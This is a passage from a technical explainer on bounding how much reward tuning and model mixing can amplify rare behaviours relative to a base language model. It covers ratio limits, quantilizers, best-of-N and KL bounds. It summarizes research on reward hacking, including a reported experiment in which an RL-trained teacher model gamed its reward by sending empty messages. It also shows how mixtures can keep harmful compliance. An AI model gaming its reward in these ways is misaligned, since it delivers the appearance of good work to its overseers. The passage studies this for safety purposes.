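The limit also holds for any group of responses, such as all those that contain dangerous instructions. In the worst case, every response in the group earns 1 and every other response earns 0. The mixture then multiplies the group's odds by exactly exp(λ/β). With β = 0.1, this gives:

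| λ | Largest possible ratio | Highest probability of a behaviour with base probability 1 in 10,000 | Clean base-model samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 69% | 6.5 million |
| 0.5 | 148 | 1.5% | 44,000 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.07% | 2,200 |

The last column is for someone who wants to be 95% confident that the mixture misbehaves less than 1% of the time. It shows how many base-model responses, to prompts like those in actual use, they would have to check without finding a single bad one. (If n samples contain no bad response, the true rate is probably below 3/n.)

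A hundred or so samples without a harmful response are therefore weak evidence that a model won't produce one. With 128 attempts per prompt, Bhatnagar's tuned image generator solved 20 prompts that the base model did not. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved half of those 20. A harmful response can be as rare as those correct images were, and as easy to miss.

If rewards span a range of R instead of 1, the limit is exp(λR/β). For a reward model without a fixed range, β alone gives no limit. A tuned model that isn't the exact optimum can exceed the limit. But for any pair of models, the sequence-level mixture with λ between 0 and 1 never has a larger maximum ratio than the tuned model.

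### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which directly limits how many times more likely an action can become than under a base distribution. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others are never taken. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's 2016 workshop paper, gives the guarantee that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost of at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times.

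The exact mixture gives the same kind of guarantee, with exp(λ/β) in place of 1/q. At β = 0.1, λ = 0.23 gives a limit of 10 and λ = 0.46 gives a limit of 100. Unlike this limit, the quantilizer's does not depend on the range of the reward or on how well training went, because the quantilizer uses only the ranking.

A quantilizer has the highest expected reward for a given maximum ratio between a response's probability and its probability under the base model, while a geometric mixture has the highest for a given KL divergence from the base model. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the tuned model makes C 3.43 times as likely as the base model does, with an expected reward of 1.06 and a divergence of 0.30. A quantilizer with the same maximum ratio has an expected reward of 1.34 but a divergence of 0.94. A mixture with that divergence would have an expected reward of about 1.52.

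Best-of-N sampling easily gives a similar limit. We generate N responses from the base model and keep the one with the highest reward. We can keep a response only if it is among the N, so its probability is at most N times its base probability. Bhatnagar cites a bound of log N − (N − 1)/N on the KL divergence, which is 1.84 nats for N = 16. We can rank the responses by the implied reward, which requires only the same two checkpoints. The limit holds however inaccurate that reward is. Choosing the best of seven gives about the same limit as λ = 0.2 at β = 0.1.

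MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One problem is that the limits multiply with repetition. In a conversation with five responses, each rewarded separately, the limit at λ = 0.2 is 7.4⁵, or about 22,000, the same as for a single response at λ = 1.

### What the KL divergence alone guarantees

Often we can measure the mixture's KL divergence from the base model but don't know β or the range of the reward. Suppose some event has probability p under the base model and a under the mixture. Sorting all responses into those where the event happens and those where it doesn't can't increase the divergence, so a total divergence of K implies

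a · log(a/p) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − p)) ≤ K

For an event with a base probability of 1 in 10,000, the highest probability this allows is:

| KL divergence (nats) | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 9.2 | 100% |

This guarantee is much weaker than the limit on the ratio. If the event becomes 100 times rarer under the base model, the highest probability that the ratio limit allows falls by a factor of up to 100. The highest probability in the table for 1 nat falls only from 16% to 9.5%.

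Rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so the earlier formula for the rate of change of the divergence implies a divergence of at most λ²/(8β²), which is 0.5 nats at β = 0.1 and λ = 0.2. This bound alone would allow the event to have a probability of almost 9%, but the ratio limit for the same mixture shows that it can't exceed 0.07%.

### What the token-level mixture keeps

In a token-level mixture, the ratio for a whole response is the tuned model's ratio to the power λ, divided by the product of the normalizers. When λ is above 1, every normalizer is at least 1, so the limit of exp(λ/β) still holds. When λ is between 0 and 1, the range someone would choose for safety, the normalizers are at most 1. Dividing by them can push the ratio past the limit, so the guarantee for whole responses fails.

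Suppose β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. The base model starts with a certain unusual token in one of every 10,000 responses, and it follows that token with a particular second token 1% of the time. This two-token response earns a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. Compared with the base model, the response is 148 times as likely under the exact mixture, 891 times as likely under the token-level mixture, and about 21,600 times as likely under the tuned model.

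The ratio limit holds for each token, but small increases compound over a long response. The sequential Monte Carlo correction only approximately restores the limit for whole responses.

With any pair of models and any λ, a developer can instead enforce a limit by rejecting responses that exceed it. The software already computes each token's probability under both the mixture and the base model, so it can calculate the ratio of the finished response's probability under the mixture to its probability under the base model. If the ratio exceeds 100, the software discards the response and tries again. If it discards 5% of responses, no response ends up more than 100/0.95, or about 105, times as likely as under the base model.

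The KL guarantee applies to any two distributions, so it also covers the token-level mixture, provided we use that mixture's own total divergence. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is enough for an event with a base probability of 1 in 10,000 to become certain.

### When the base model behaves badly

All of these guarantees are relative to the base model. If that model complies with a harmful request, as Zephyr's SFT checkpoint did in tests by Liu and colleagues, lowering λ makes the mixture less safe. A pretrained model has had even less training than an SFT checkpoint in what to refuse.

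The ratio limit also applies to decreases, so every response is at least exp(−λ/β) times as likely under the mixture as under the base model. If the base model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time, then at β = 0.1 and λ = 0.2 the exact mixture still complies at least 55% of the time, however strongly the reward discourages it. Full tuning at λ = 1 could lower the compliance rate to 0.04%.

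Some behaviours are more common in the mixture than in either original model. Suppose the base model answers a harmful request with full instructions 90% of the time, a general overview 9% and a refusal 1%, and the rewards for these are 0, 0.5 and 1. With β = 0.1, the tuned model gives the overview 5.7% of the time, but the exact mixture at λ = 0.5 gives it 31.5% of the time. As λ decreases, the expected reward falls steadily, but an undesirable response with a middling reward can become more common before it becomes rarer. Testing only the two original models would miss this increase.

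A negative λ reverses the implied reward, so the mixture favours what the tuning discouraged.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Even with a trustworthy base model, a small KL divergence may not prevent reward hacking. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of a response's true value and an error. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model (the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential), some models earn an arbitrarily high expected reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model. If only the error is heavy-tailed, these models may be no better than the base model in true value.

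The proof works by moving a small share of the probability to responses with very high rewards. Moving 1% to rewards above 1,000, or 0.01% to rewards above 100,000, raises the expected reward by about 10. The table compares a heavy tail, where a response from the base model has a reward above t with probability t⁻³, with a light tail, where that probability is e⁻ᵗ.

| Reward exceeded | Share of probability | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
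|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence approaches zero as the rewards get more extreme. With the light tail, it stays near 10 nats.

This can't happen with a bounded reward such as pass or fail. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then lowering the KL coefficient raises the true value without limit. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Producing the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only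 0.026.

These results make the heavy-tailed failure look unlikely for the models tested, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Light tails don't guarantee safety either, because the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. For example, if the reward is accurate for very good and very bad responses but has large errors for middling ones, selecting for an extreme reward picks middling responses whose rewards are overestimated. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2024) observe that over-optimization still harms models trained on fixed datasets, despite the wide use of KL regularization.

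If the tuned model has learned such an exploit, the exploit's probability under the mixture depends heavily on λ. Suppose it has probability one in a billion under the base model and 1% under the tuned one. The exact mixture then produces it about three times in a million at λ = 0.5 and nearly always at λ = 2.

### When the base model cannot rule out bad behaviour

A model pretrained to predict human text may give some probability to things that people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that reward training can exploit this. Suppose people never take some action, while the base and tuned models each take it 1% of the time. The tuned model's divergence from the base model is zero and the people's divergence from the base model is only 0.01, but the tuned model's divergence from the people is infinite.

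Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized base model that weighs every computable explanation of its training data and favours simple ones. In a new situation, such a model gives some weight to the possibility that people will switch to a simple behaviour they have never shown before. If that weight is 1 in 1,000, a tuned model can adopt the behaviour permanently, and its total KL divergence from the base model will be at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the behaviour continues. They prove that policies with nearly the highest possible reward can also have a small KL divergence, because a program that searches for high reward is short. More training data helps extremely slowly, since simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

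They tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open pretrained model. A model trained by reinforcement learning played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. It had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation instead of a fixed β. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, because the student then also sent empty messages, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty messages. After those, the base model also assigned high probability to more empty messages.

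GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat model's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat model's in 85%. With a budget of 10 nats, empty messages were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and with 20 nats they were more frequent in the longer ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

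A KL divergence of ten nats from the base model is enough for a tuned model to always show a behaviour that the base model shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent like this even that often, so the base model probably overestimates how often it happens. They acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, and real language models are far from the idealized predictor.

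A small λ helps here if the ratio limit holds. At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, a behaviour with a base probability of 1 in 22,000 can rise to at most about 1 in 3,000. The mixture would still show the behaviour more often than people do.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with a more cautious one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the trusted people gives it. If three such models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the cautious model gives it 0. The cautious model's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system requests help from a person. As long as the plausible models include the true one, a tuned model's divergence from the cautious model is at least as large as its divergence from the trusted people, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The exact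 method requires too much computation to run, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test.
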